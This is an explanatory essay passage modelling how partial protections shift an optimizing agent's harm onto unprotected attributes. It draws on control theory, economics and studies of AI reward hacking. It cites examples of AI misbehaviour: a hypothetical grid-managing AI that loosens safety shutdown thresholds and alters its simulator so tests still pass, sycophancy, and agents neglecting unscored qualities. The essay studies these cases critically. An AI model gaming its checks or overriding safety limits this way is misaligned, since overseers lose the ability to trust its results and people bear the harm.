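| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | (none left) | 0 |

Once n drops below R divided by the limit (here 12/5 = 2.4), the agent pushes every unprotected attribute to its floor, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Protecting another attribute cannot push the rest any lower, so total harm falls with each protection, whatever the value of p.

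With squared harm, only protecting all twelve attributes improves on protecting none. Harm is highest when ten are protected, and with eleven it is still 25, about twice what it was with none. With linear harm, the total stays at 12 until the limit takes effect, then drops to 10, 5 and 0 with ten, eleven and twelve attributes protected.

### A conservation law in feedback control

Real agents rarely need an exactly fixed amount, but engineers have proved a conservation law of this kind for feedback control. A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and corrects it, as an autopilot does with an aircraft. Disturbances arrive at many frequencies, from slow drifts to rapid shaking. The controller's *sensitivity* at a frequency ω, written |S(ω)|, is the size of a disturbance's effect with the controller on, divided by its size with the controller off. A value of ½ means feedback halves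 the effect, and a value of 2 means feedback doubles it.

Bode's sensitivity integral, which takes its name from the engineer Hendrik Bode, fixes the total of the logarithm of sensitivity over all frequencies:

∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × (the sum of the system's rates of instability).

If the system and controller are each stable on their own, the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies must come with an equal deterioration, on the logarithmic scale, at others. If the system is unstable, the right-hand side is positive and deterioration exceeds improvement. In *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) proposes calling the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

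Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, states the law for a linear system with one input and one output, whose properties do not change over time. The feedback must keep the combined system stable, and the loop's response must fall at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. In the lecture *Bode Integral*, Frazzoli (2011) shows that if the response falls only as fast as 1/ω, an extra term enters the right-hand side and can make the total negative, so improvement can exceed deterioration.

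In practice, nearly all the improvement and deterioration must fit within a finite band of frequencies. The law alone would seem to let a designer spread the deterioration over infinitely many frequencies, so thinly that nobody would notice. Stein argues that this would require precise control of the loop over an enormous range, while physical equipment behaves predictably only up to some limit. Above that limit, the designer can make sure that the response fades but cannot shape it.

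Suppose we ignore that error, and the controller halves a stable system's sensitivity over a fraction q of the band. The logarithms must add up to zero, so feedback must multiply sensitivity in the rest of the band by a geometric average of 2 to the power q/(1 − q). This factor is 2 when q is one half, 8 when it is three quarters and 512 when it is nine tenths. It grows so fast because each improved frequency adds to the reduction that must be offset and leaves fewer frequencies to offset it.

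An unstable system is closer to the fixed-need model, because the designer has a load to place even without improving anything. Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. It had an instability rate of 6 radians per second and, by his estimate, a usable band of 40 radians per second. The total load is 6π, or about 18.8, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.6 everywhere if spread evenly over the band. If the designer requires that feedback make nothing worse over half the band, sensitivity in the other half rises to about 2.6. Protecting nine tenths of the band raises it to about 111 in the remaining tenth. The load at each frequency is the logarithm of sensitivity, so sensitivity is an exponential function of the load, which is strongly convex.

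The X-29's designers also wanted good performance at low frequencies. Stein calculates that this made a peak sensitivity of about 1.75 unavoidable, which was too high to guarantee the usual military stability margins. Several teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only because it was exempted from the specification. Grauer confirms the numbers in this analysis but disputes the reasons for ending the usable band at 40. One reason was that the airframe begins to bend at about that frequency, but NASA documents put the first bending at about 70. If the usable band extended to 70, the same formula would give a peak of only about 1.4, because the required sensitivity would be spread over more frequencies.

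## When the agent can settle for less

The agent in the fixed-need model makes up every shortfall, however much effort that takes. The model below lets the agent stop when the next unit isn't worth the effort. Neither model is a published result.

### The model

The agent takes R units in total and gains aR − bR²/2 from them. The first unit is worth about a, and each further unit is worth b less than the one before. Taking x units from one attribute requires γx²/2 in effort, so each further unit from the same attribute takes γ more effort than the last. There are n identical unprotected attributes, none of them close to its floor. Protection and the baseline for harm are the same as in the fixed-need model.

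The agent keeps taking from an attribute until the next unit is worth no more than the effort it requires. That unit is worth a − bR and requires effort γx, so the agent stops where

a − bR = γx.

The left-hand side is the same for every attribute, so each unprotected attribute loses the same amount, and R = nx. Substituting this into the equation gives

x = a/(bn + γ) and R = an/(bn + γ).

Let a = 12, b = 1 and γ = 4. If taking required no effort, the agent would stop at 12 units, the amount the agent in the fixed-need model had to have. With effort, it takes less:

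| Unprotected attributes (n) | Loss on each (x) | Total taken (R) | Total squared harm | Displacement share if one more is protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.75 | 9 | 6.75 | 73% |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 | 43% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.76 | 0% |

Each remaining attribute still loses more each time another is protected, but the last one left unprotected loses only 2.4, compared with 12 when the need was fixed. Total squared harm rises at first and then falls, even though no attribute reaches its floor. It falls because the agent gives up more and more of what it would have taken.

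### How much of the damage moves

When designers protect an attribute, the agent can replace some of what it was taking from that attribute by taking more from the others. The displacement share is the fraction it replaces. Suppose each of the twelve attributes is losing 0.75 and designers protect one. The loss on each of the other eleven rises to 0.8, a total increase of 0.55. The displacement share is therefore 0.55/0.75, or about 73%, and the agent goes without the remaining 0.2.

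In general, protecting one of n attributes raises the loss on each of the others by a fraction b/(b(n − 1) + γ) of what it was. There are n − 1 of them, so

displacement share = b(n − 1)/(b(n − 1) + γ).

Dividing the top and bottom of the expression for x by b gives x = (a/b)/(n + γ/b), which is easier to interpret. With the numbers above, x = 12/(n + 4), so the agent behaves as if it needed 12 units and spread them evenly over n real attributes and four imaginary ones. The load on the imaginary attributes is the amount the agent goes without. When designers protect one of twelve real attributes, its load spreads over the other eleven and the four imaginary ones, so 11/15 of it damages other real attributes. When they protect one of two, its load spreads over one real attribute and four imaginary ones, so only 1/5 of it damages the other real attribute.

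The fixed-need model is the limit as b becomes very large while a/b stays at 12. The agent then loses a lot if it falls even slightly short of 12 units, and the number of imaginary attributes, γ/b, approaches zero. With b = 100, protecting one of two attributes raises the loss on the other from 5.9 to 11.5, and the displacement share is 96%.

### When protection starts to reduce total harm

Total squared harm is a²n/(bn + γ)², which is highest when n = γ/b attributes are unprotected, or four in the example. If designers start with four or fewer unprotected attributes, each one they protect reduces total harm. If they start with twelve, each of the first eight protections increases total harm, and it doesn't fall below its starting level until they have protected eleven.

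The peak in total harm depends on how convex the harm is. If taking x units does harm xᵖ, with p above 1, the peak is at n = γ/(b(p − 1)). That is eight attributes when p is 1.5 and two when p is 3. If harm is linear, there is no peak, because total harm equals the total taken, which falls each time an attribute is protected.

A simpler test uses only the displacement share. It applies when, before protection, all the attributes are losing the same amount x and the harm to each is xᵖ. The last unit taken from an attribute then does p times as much harm as the average unit. Protecting the attribute prevents the harm from all its units, but each displaced unit falls on an attribute that has already lost x, so it does at least as much harm as the last unit did. Protection therefore raises total harm whenever the displacement share is 1/p or more. That threshold is one half for squared harm and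 one quarter for harm that rises with the fourth power, as road wear roughly does. Total harm can also rise when the share is slightly below the threshold.

### The Le Chatelier–Samuelson principle

The fall in the total amount taken is an example of a general result about optimization. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1970) described how he had made a vague principle from thermodynamics, named after Le Chatelier, mathematically precise. Suppose wages rise and a firm cuts its use of labor. If the firm cannot change how much land it uses, it will cut labor by no more than it would if it could adjust both.

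Samuelson noted that when wages rise, a firm cuts labor more if it can also adjust its land, whether the two inputs are substitutes or complements. If land can replace labor, the firm uses more land, which further reduces its need for labor. If land and labor work best together, the firm gives up some land, which makes the remaining labor less useful, so it cuts labor further. Fixing the amount of land prevents this second cut in both cases.

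The principle applies to constraints that are "just binding", meaning that the agent's initial choice already satisfies them. If the agent initially has no use for the resource (a = 0), it takes nothing, so it already satisfies any rule against taking from some attributes. If a then rises to 12, the agent takes 9 units with twelve attributes available, 6 with four and 2.4 with one. Each additional rule reduces the total increase in what it takes.

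Kreickemeier (2003) points out in *The Le Châtelier Principle in the Theory of International Trade* that the general form of the principle covers only very small changes. Suen, Tseng and Silberberg (2000) show in *The LeChatelier principle* that the principle also holds for large changes in a firm's demand for an input, as long as that input and the fixed one do not switch between being substitutes and complements. No such switch happens in this model, because taking a unit from any attribute always makes the next unit less valuable, whichever attribute it comes from. We can also see directly from the formula for R that the total falls with every protection.

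In this model, protecting some attributes increases the loss on each remaining one only because the attributes are substitutes for one another. If taking from one attribute made it easier to take from another, protecting the first could also reduce the damage to the second. The principle therefore doesn't imply that damage to the remaining attributes must increase. Kreickemeier corrects a similar mistake in another writer's 1985 paper on trade, which described the principle as making the unconstrained variables respond more strongly.

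### Penalties instead of prohibitions

Designers may also discourage a loss without forbidding it. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2022) extends the principle from fixed variables to almost any adjustment cost, as long as a smaller change never costs more than a larger one in the same direction. However, the theorem assumes the agent's choices are complements, so it does not settle what happens when the agent can replace one attribute with another.

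The model can be used to answer that question for a simple kind of penalty. Suppose designers penalize taking from eight of twelve unprotected attributes, so that each unit taken from those eight reduces the agent's payoff by twice as much as before. The agent then takes 0.5 from each penalized attribute and 1 from each of the other four. Total squared harm falls from 6.75 to 6. Forbidding the agent to take from those eight would instead have raised the harm to 9.

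Doubling the cost is the best penalty of this kind for those eight attributes. A weaker penalty leaves too much of the loss on them, and a stronger one shifts too much to the other four. Because harm is convex, a small loss on each penalized attribute does little damage but prevents a larger loss on the unpenalized ones.

### The waterbed effect in mobile telephony

Economists have measured displacement in the market for mobile phone calls. When someone calls a mobile phone from a landline, the landline company pays the mobile network a fee, called the termination rate, for completing the call. The caller can't choose the other person's network, so each network has a monopoly over calls to its own subscribers and can charge a high fee. Regulators in many countries capped these fees in the early 2000s, which protected landline callers. But the networks could still raise their own subscribers'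 bills, a response economists call the "waterbed" effect.

Genakos and Valletti (2009), in *Testing the "Waterbed" Effect in Mobile Telephony*, explain why bills might rise. Each new subscriber brings in termination fees, so networks offer cheap deals to attract subscribers. When the fees fall, each subscriber is worth less, and the deals get worse. In their model, the increase in each bill for every euro of fees lost per subscriber is

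(1 − α)²/((1 − α)² + αα₀),

where α is one network's share of all potential customers and α₀ is the share of people who have no mobile phone. With three networks at 30% each and 10% of people without a phone, a loss of one euro raises the bill by 94 cents. With two networks at 30% each and 40% without a phone, it raises the bill by 80 cents. If everyone has a phone and the networks compete, it raises the bill by the full euro. The displacement is incomplete when some people would rather go without a phone than pay more, because the networks then lose customers if they raise bills too far.

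To test the prediction, Genakos and Valletti compared bills in more than twenty countries between 2002 and early 2006. Regulators introduced the caps at different times and with different severity. Each quarter, the economists recorded the cheapest deal on each of a country's two largest networks for three fixed patterns of phone use. They removed lasting differences between networks and trends common to all countries, then used regulation as an "instrument", meaning they considered only the changes in termination fees that regulation explained. This works only if regulation affected bills solely through those fees. They defend that assumption by noting that regulators did not directly control what subscribers paid.

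Regulation cut termination fees by about 10% and raised mobile bills by about 5%, or roughly 25 euros a year per subscriber. Estimates of the increase in bills range from 2% to 15%. Bills began to rise slightly in the three quarters before the caps took effect and kept rising as regulators tightened the caps, so a study of only the first few months would have understated the effect.

These figures are percentages of different amounts, so they do not imply a displacement share of one half. Genakos and Valletti looked at profits instead, which would stay the same if losses were fully displaced. Their simplest measure of regulation gives a 12.5% fall in profits, but the estimate is imprecise. Two measures that also reflect how strict the caps were give falls of only 0.3% and 1.3%, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that bills rose is therefore much stronger than the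 evidence that the networks absorbed part of the loss. Vodafone, a mobile network with a stake in the outcome, provided funding for the research.

The effect later faded. Genakos and Valletti, in *Evaluating a Decade of Mobile Termination Rate Regulation* (2015), extended the data to 27 countries and through 2011. With the same measure of regulation for both periods, a 10% cut in fees raised bills by about 7.6% in 2002–2006 but by 0.8% over the whole decade, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

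They attribute the change to the growth of calls between mobile phones. A network receives fees for incoming calls from other mobile networks but pays fees for outgoing ones, so a cap also reduces its costs and can increase competition. In Britain, the volume of calls between different mobile networks was about the same as that from landlines to mobiles in 2005, but more than four times as large by 2012. The waterbed effect persisted in countries that introduced caps when mobile traffic was still relatively low, but did not appear in those that introduced them later, when traffic was high.

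### More capable agents

In the model, the displacement share also depends on how capable the agent is. A smaller γ means the agent needs less effort to take the same amount. The table gives total squared harm for agents of different ability, with a = 12 and b = 1. The last column is the limit as γ approaches zero, which matches the fixed-need model.

| Unprotected attributes (n) | γ = 16 | γ = 4 | γ = 1 | γ near 0 |
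|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.2 | 6.75 | 10.2 | 12 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 8 | 14.2 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 9 | 23.0 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 8 | 32 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.76 | 36 | 144 |

When designers protect the first of the twelve attributes, the least capable agent makes up 41% of what it was taking from that attribute by taking more from the others, while the agent with γ = 1 makes up 92%. Harm also peaks at a smaller number of unprotected attributes when the agent is more capable. For the least capable agent, the peak would be at sixteen, more than there are, so every protection reduces harm. For the agent with γ = 1, the peak is at one, so harm keeps rising until the designers protect the last attribute. Designers who tested eight protections on the least capable agent would see harm fall by about a third, but the same protections would more than double the harm from the agent with γ = 1.

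Making the agent less capable reduces the loss on every unprotected attribute, including any that the designers have not thought of. With nothing protected, raising γ from 4 to 16 lowers total squared harm from 6.75 to 2.2. Protecting eleven of the twelve attributes and leaving γ at 4 would reduce the harm by less. But with γ at 16, the agent obtains about 5 units instead of 9.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general case for limiting capability when designers cannot write a complete objective. They consider an AI that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. In one example, an AI manages an energy grid's software and earns a higher score for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. As with Arbital's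 happiness-maximizing AI, designers can correct each failure they discover but cannot list them all in advance. The paper's first theorem gives a minimum amount of information about people's preferences that the score must contain to keep a very capable agent safe, and they argue that this amount is impractically large. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, although an extension allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value. Their "Goldilocks' Law" shows that even a score with very little information can produce better results than uninformed behavior if the agent's optimization is limited by the right amount. It proves that a suitable score and limit exist but does not give a way to find them. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that limiting capability reduces the good an AI can do, and suggest having it keep learning people's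 preferences while it works.

The model shows a similar pattern if people gain 1 from every unit the agent obtains and suffer the squared harm. With twelve unprotected attributes, the net benefit is zero when the agent is too weak to take anything, peaks at 3 when γ = 12, and returns to zero as γ approaches zero. If designers protect eight attributes, the best γ rises to 20 and the maximum net benefit falls to 1, while an agent with γ near zero leaves people 24 worse off than if it took nothing. In this example, the more attributes designers protect, short of all of them, the more tightly they need to limit the agent.

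## When effort is limited and only some qualities are scored

An agent can also harm an attribute by neglecting it. For example, a teacher who spends the whole afternoon on test preparation leaves no time to encourage pupils' curiosity. In these models, the budget is the agent's own effort, every attribute needs some of it, and protecting an attribute means rewarding the agent for it. Unlike the agents in the earlier models, the agent may also care a little about attributes that earn no reward.

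### Why a fixed wage can beat a bonus

Economists were puzzled that many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and pay for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by looking at jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their cases was a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

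Suppose a teacher divides time between tested and untested skills, and does some untested teaching without being paid extra for it. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the school of one more hour on each. Let d be the hours of untested teaching that the teacher drops for every hour added to tested skills. In condensed notation, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per hour of tested teaching is

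best bonus = (B₁ − d × B₂)/(1 + ρσ²c).

The denominator reflects risk and depends on the teacher's dislike of uncertain pay (ρ), the noise in the test (σ²) and how much the bonus must rise to obtain another hour (c). It is 1 when the test is perfectly accurate. The numerator is the value of an hour of tested teaching minus the value of the untested teaching it displaces.

If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is 6 even with a perfect test. If d is 0.9, the best bonus falls to 2.8. If untested teaching is then worth 12 an hour instead of 8, the best bonus is slightly negative. A negative bonus would reward teachers for lowering test scores, which they could easily do on purpose, so the practical choice in that case is no bonus.

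Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 describes a more extreme case. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of it. The contractor is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't care how they are divided, so under a fixed wage the contractor divides them as the homeowner asks. But any bonus for speed, however small, makes speed the most profitable use of every hour. Attention to detail then drops to zero, and the job loses all its value. This happens abruptly because hours are fully interchangeable and the contractor has no preference between tasks. Under milder assumptions, a weak bonus can be best.

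The pay practices they cite fit the theory. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their stores and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees also own the long-term value of their stores, so a strong reward for this month's sales tempts them less to run the stores down.

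More direct evidence comes from American nursing homes, which had to publish report cards on some aspects of their care. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that scores improved on the reported aspects and worsened on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, so they seem to have shifted effort from the unreported aspects to the reported ones. However, the evidence on report cards is mixed, since unreported care for patients arriving from hospital improved overall.

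Besides weakening the reward, an employer can forbid competing activities, such as personal phone calls, which makes the unmeasured part of the job more attractive by comparison. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another, so that a strong bonus for the first cannot draw effort away from the second's tasks. This split is impossible when the measurable and unmeasurable qualities belong to the same piece of work, as speed and care do.

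*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied the idea to AI. Designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is hard. Designers may therefore need to reward quick arrival only weakly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the objective altogether.

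### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build a similar model of AI training. An AI's output has L qualities, such as accuracy and brevity. An evaluation system scores m of them, using human ratings, automated checks or a reward model (a model trained to score outputs). The AI divides a fixed budget of effort among the qualities, and each further unit of effort improves a quality by less than the last. The output's true value is the sum of the qualities, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ. The score puts its own weight rᵢ on each quality it covers.

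The agent behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities, with these weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored quality
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored quality

The number λ is the weight the agent puts on its score, and 1 − λ is the weight it puts on what people value. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation. They assume only that the agent's choices fit the weighted sum of the two, not that the agent calculates it.

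Their Proposition 1 covers any λ strictly between 0 and 1 and any system that scores some qualities but not all. As long as every quality would receive some effort, each unscored quality receives less than it would in the best allocation, and total value is lower than it could be. This follows from the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight, which is 1 − λ for every unscored quality and higher for every scored one. If an unscored quality received at least as much effort as in the best allocation, so would every other quality, because its ratio is at least as high. The scored qualities would receive strictly more, so the total would exceed the budget.

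Wang and Huang call this ratio the distortion index. Designers can calculate it before deployment if they can estimate the true weights and how strongly the reward model responds to each quality. One of the paper's examples is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Human raters may struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, in which case the score gives too much weight to user satisfaction relative to accuracy.

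### Ten qualities and ten units of effort

Proposition 1 compares one evaluation system with the ideal, so it does not cover what happens when designers score one more quality. The following example is not in the paper but satisfies its assumptions. There are ten qualities and ten units of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. All the true weights are 1, all the score weights are 3, and λ is 0.5. The agent then puts a weight of 2 on each scored quality and 0.5 on each unscored one.

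The agent shifts effort until another unit would be worth the same to it everywhere. With square roots, this makes effort proportional to the square of the agent's weight, so a scored quality receives 16 times as much effort as an unscored one. The effort on each unscored quality is

10 × 0.25/(4m + 0.25(10 − m)) = 2.5/(2.5 + 3.75m).

| Scored qualities (m) | Effort on each scored quality | Effort on each unscored quality | Total value |
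|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none scored) | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 8.6 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.07 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 1 | (none unscored) | 10 |

Every added score leaves less effort for each quality that is still unscored. Total value falls at first and then recovers. With two qualities scored, those two contribute 2 each and the other eight contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 8. The total is 8.1 with three scored and 8.3 with four, so designers who already score one quality would have to add three more to improve on their current result. Once most qualities are scored, the agent spreads its effort fairly evenly again, but only scoring all ten does as well as scoring none.

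If the agent gives a scored quality k times as much weight as an unscored one, total value is lowest when L/(1 + k) qualities are scored, and that minimum is 2√k/(1 + k) of the best possible value. In the example k is 4, so total value is lowest with two scored qualities, at 80% of the best possible.

The example assumes that an unscored agent spends all ten units of effort and divides them exactly as people would want, so scores can only make things worse. In practice, scores may also induce more effort. With two qualities scored, the agent would have to supply 15.6 units instead of 10 to bring total value back to 10. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for extra effort, which is why it can favor a positive bonus.

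Each unscored quality has a distortion index of 0.5 however many qualities designers score, but its effort falls from 0.4 when one quality is scored to 0.07 when nine are. The index does not reflect this loss because it is calculated only from the quality's own weights, while effort also depends on the weights of all the competing qualities.

For the same reason, Wang and Huang's Corollary 1 is wrong where it implies that a scored quality with an index below 1 receives too little effort. Suppose designers score one quality with a weight of 0.5. Its index is 0.75, but it receives 2 units of effort, twice the ideal amount, because the other nine have an index of 0.5. The index is more reliable as a ranking, since a higher index does mean more effort if all qualities have the same true weight and respond to effort in the same way.

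*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a "distortion index" inspired by the paper but defined differently. It measures how thoroughly an evaluation's test cases cover each quality compared with the best-covered one. A quality with no test cases gets the maximum score of 1 regardless of how many other qualities the tests cover, so this index cannot detect displacement either.

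### How strongly the agent follows its score

The case against scoring only a few qualities depends on λ and on the score weights. This table gives the total value for four versions of the example.

| Scored qualities (m) | λ = 0.5, score weights 1 | λ = 0.5, score weights 3 | λ = 0.9, score weights 3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | (undefined) |
| 1 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
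| 2 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At λ = 1, which Wang and Huang exclude, the agent cares only about its score. It puts no effort into unscored qualities, much as the agent in the budget model reduces them to their minimum. Each score after the first helps because it spreads the agent's effort over one more quality. With no scores, this agent has no reason to prefer one allocation over another.

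At λ = 0.9, scoring the first quality destroys more than half the value, but scoring each additional one recovers some of it. The loss is much smaller when the scores have low weights. With weights of 1 and λ = 0.5, it never exceeds 6%, and it would shrink to zero as the weights did. This matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for weak rewards.

Going from five scored qualities to nine adds 2.2 to total value when λ is 0.9 but only 1.1 when it is 0.5, so wider scoring helps more when the agent cares less about anything that isn't scored. This pattern holds over much of the table and contradicts Wang and Huang's description of wider scoring and a lower λ as complements, meaning that each is worth more when combined with the other.

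All these figures assume that each new score adds to the total weight of the scores. Designers might instead divide a fixed total among the scored qualities. Suppose that total is 10 and λ is 0.5, so that one scored quality gets a weight of 10, two get 5 each, and so on. Each unscored quality then receives 0.08 units of effort with one quality scored, 0.13 with two, 0.2 with five and 0.24 with nine. Total value rises from 5.5 to 7.1, 8.9 and 9.9. Scoring one quality is still far worse than scoring none, but each new score after that helps the qualities that remain unscored, because it weakens the existing scores that draw effort away from them.

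A larger budget does not change the pattern. If the agent has 20 units of effort instead of 10, it spends twice as much on every quality. With two qualities scored, it still loses 20% of the best possible value, but total value rises from 8 to 11.3. Greater capability therefore looks better here than in the model where an agent takes resources until the effort outweighs the gain. Wang and Huang conjecture that the pattern breaks down above some level of capability, when an agent can gain more by making its output harder to evaluate than by improving it. Making the agent more capable could then reduce total value. They give only a partial argument for this.

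### Agents with many tools

Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking gets worse as agents gain tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted. Each tool adds at least one quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent properly passes one tool's output to the other. The number of qualities therefore grows with the square of the number of tools.

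Evaluation is unlikely to keep up as tools are added. Connecting a new tool is a single job, but testing it with every existing tool takes more work each time. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the scored share of qualities approaches zero. Parts (a) and (b) of Proposition 2 prove this from the assumptions.

Part (c) adds that, with enough tools, distortion exceeds that of any system with a given unscored share. The proof relies on distortion rising steadily with the unscored share and cites Proposition 1 for this. But Proposition 1 does not show this, and the ten-quality example contradicts the claim. When the unscored share rises from 80% to 90% in that example, the loss in value falls from 2 to 1.8, and effort on each unscored quality rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

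The same thing can happen as the number of tools grows. Suppose there is one quality for each tool and one for each pair of tools, and designers score only the single-tool qualities. The other assumptions match the original example, with score weights of 3 and λ = 0.5. The last two columns compare the agent's choice with the best allocation and do not depend on the budget's size.

| Tools | Qualities | Unscored share | Effort on each unscored quality, as a share of the ideal | Value lost |
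|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 60% | 14% | 17% |
| 9 | 45 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 19 | 190 | 90% | 40% | 18% |
| 99 | 4,950 | 98% | 77% | 7% |

With 99 tools, the scored qualities are too small a part of the whole to absorb much of the budget. The absolute loss may still grow, because a system with more qualities has more value to lose. But a larger unscored share does not guarantee a larger loss. If designers scored 990 of the 4,950 qualities instead of 99, the loss would be 20% instead of 7%.

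The claim can hold if we also assume that designers strengthen the scores as the number of tools grows, so that the total weight of the scores always equals the total true weight of all the qualities. The losses in the four rows then become 15%, 29%, 45% and 73%. Whether more tools mean more distortion therefore depends on how strongly designers reward the few qualities they can still score.

Wang and Huang propose testing the prediction by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody scores. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, studies tool-using agents but varies task length with a fixed set of tools, so the prediction remains untested. *reward-lens* builds in the prediction by multiplying its index by a factor that grows with the number of tools. With ten tools the factor is about 6.6, so any index above roughly 0.15 reaches the maximum.

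One objection is that a single overall score for the finished task could cover every interaction between tools at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single number gives the agent only one direction to improve in, so it counts as scoring one quality. That reply does not fit their own model, in which the agent already maximizes a single number, the weighted sum. The number of scores matters less than which qualities affect them and how strongly. An overall score that responded to every quality would give full coverage, though perhaps with the wrong weights.

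### Scoring everything with the wrong weights

Scoring all ten qualities gives the best result in the example only because the scores, like the true values, are weighted equally. Suppose designers give one quality a score weight of 10 and the other nine a weight of 1, with λ still at 0.5. The agent then puts 7.7 of its ten units of effort into the favored quality and about 0.25 into each of the others. Total value is 7.3, lower than when any number of qualities are scored with a weight of 3 each.

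Cross and colleagues proved that an agent that values every attribute can still end at any state on the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Their Theorem 6.1 also shows that such an agent can do no worse than the least valuable state on the frontier. In the effort example, the frontier consists of every way of spending all ten units. The least valuable state puts them all into one quality, for a total of 3.2, so an agent that cares about all ten qualities may do no better than one that cares about a single score.

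Better measurement may not help. In the restaurant example, the agent has accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction, but it can still choose cheap ingredients to serve more meals because its objective gives satisfaction too little weight.

The danger depends on how strongly the attributes compete. If they did not compete at all, one state would be best for every attribute, and any objective that rewarded them all would lead to it. At the other extreme, an agent could reach the worst feasible state only if that state were on the frontier. That cannot happen in the effort example, because spending no effort on anything is worse than any state on the frontier. Cross and colleagues consider both extremes unnatural. They treat their results as a reason to limit optimization, for instance with a quantilizer, which picks from a top fraction of the available actions instead of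 always taking the best.

Weakening incentives can also help when the score's weights are wrong. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a result by the economist George Baker that an employer whose accounts weigh contributions to profit incorrectly should weaken the incentives based on them. In the example with one score weight of 10 and nine of 1, halving all ten weights raises total value from 7.3 to 8.2, because the agent's own concern for what people value then counts for more. If λ were 1, the agent would have no such concern, and halving every weight would change nothing.

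## Unequal attributes and the order in which to protect them

So far, when an agent took resources from several attributes, they were all equally easy to draw on and equally valuable to people. Real attributes differ in both respects, so the order in which designers protect them can matter more than how many they protect.

### The cheapest source first

In this invented example, an agent needs 10 units, and any one of three attributes can supply them all. Every unit from a given attribute requires the same effort, so the agent takes all 10 from the unprotected attribute that requires the least effort per unit.

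| Attribute | Cost to the agent per unit | Loss to people per unit | Harm if it supplies all 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 20 |

With no protection, the agent uses A and harm is 10. Designers who look for damage will find it only in A, so they will probably protect A first. The agent then moves its whole load to B, and harm rises to 50. The next table gives total harm for every order.

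| Order of protection | None protected | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 0 |

Harm never rises in the two orders that protect A last. People mind losing A least, so the designers should leave it unprotected until they have protected B and C. Protecting B and C at first leaves harm at 10, because the agent is damaging neither, but it means the agent has no other attribute to damage once the designers protect A.

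The averages assume that designers choose at random which attributes to protect. When they have protected two, the one left open is equally likely to be A, B or C, so expected harm is the average of 10, 50 and 20. Harm rises toward that average because the agent's first choice happened to be the least harmful. If A and B swapped their losses to people, the averages would be 50, 36.7, 26.7 and 0, and random protection would help at every step. Careless protection is therefore most likely to backfire when the easiest things to take are also the ones people value least. That may be common, since people tend to guard what they value.

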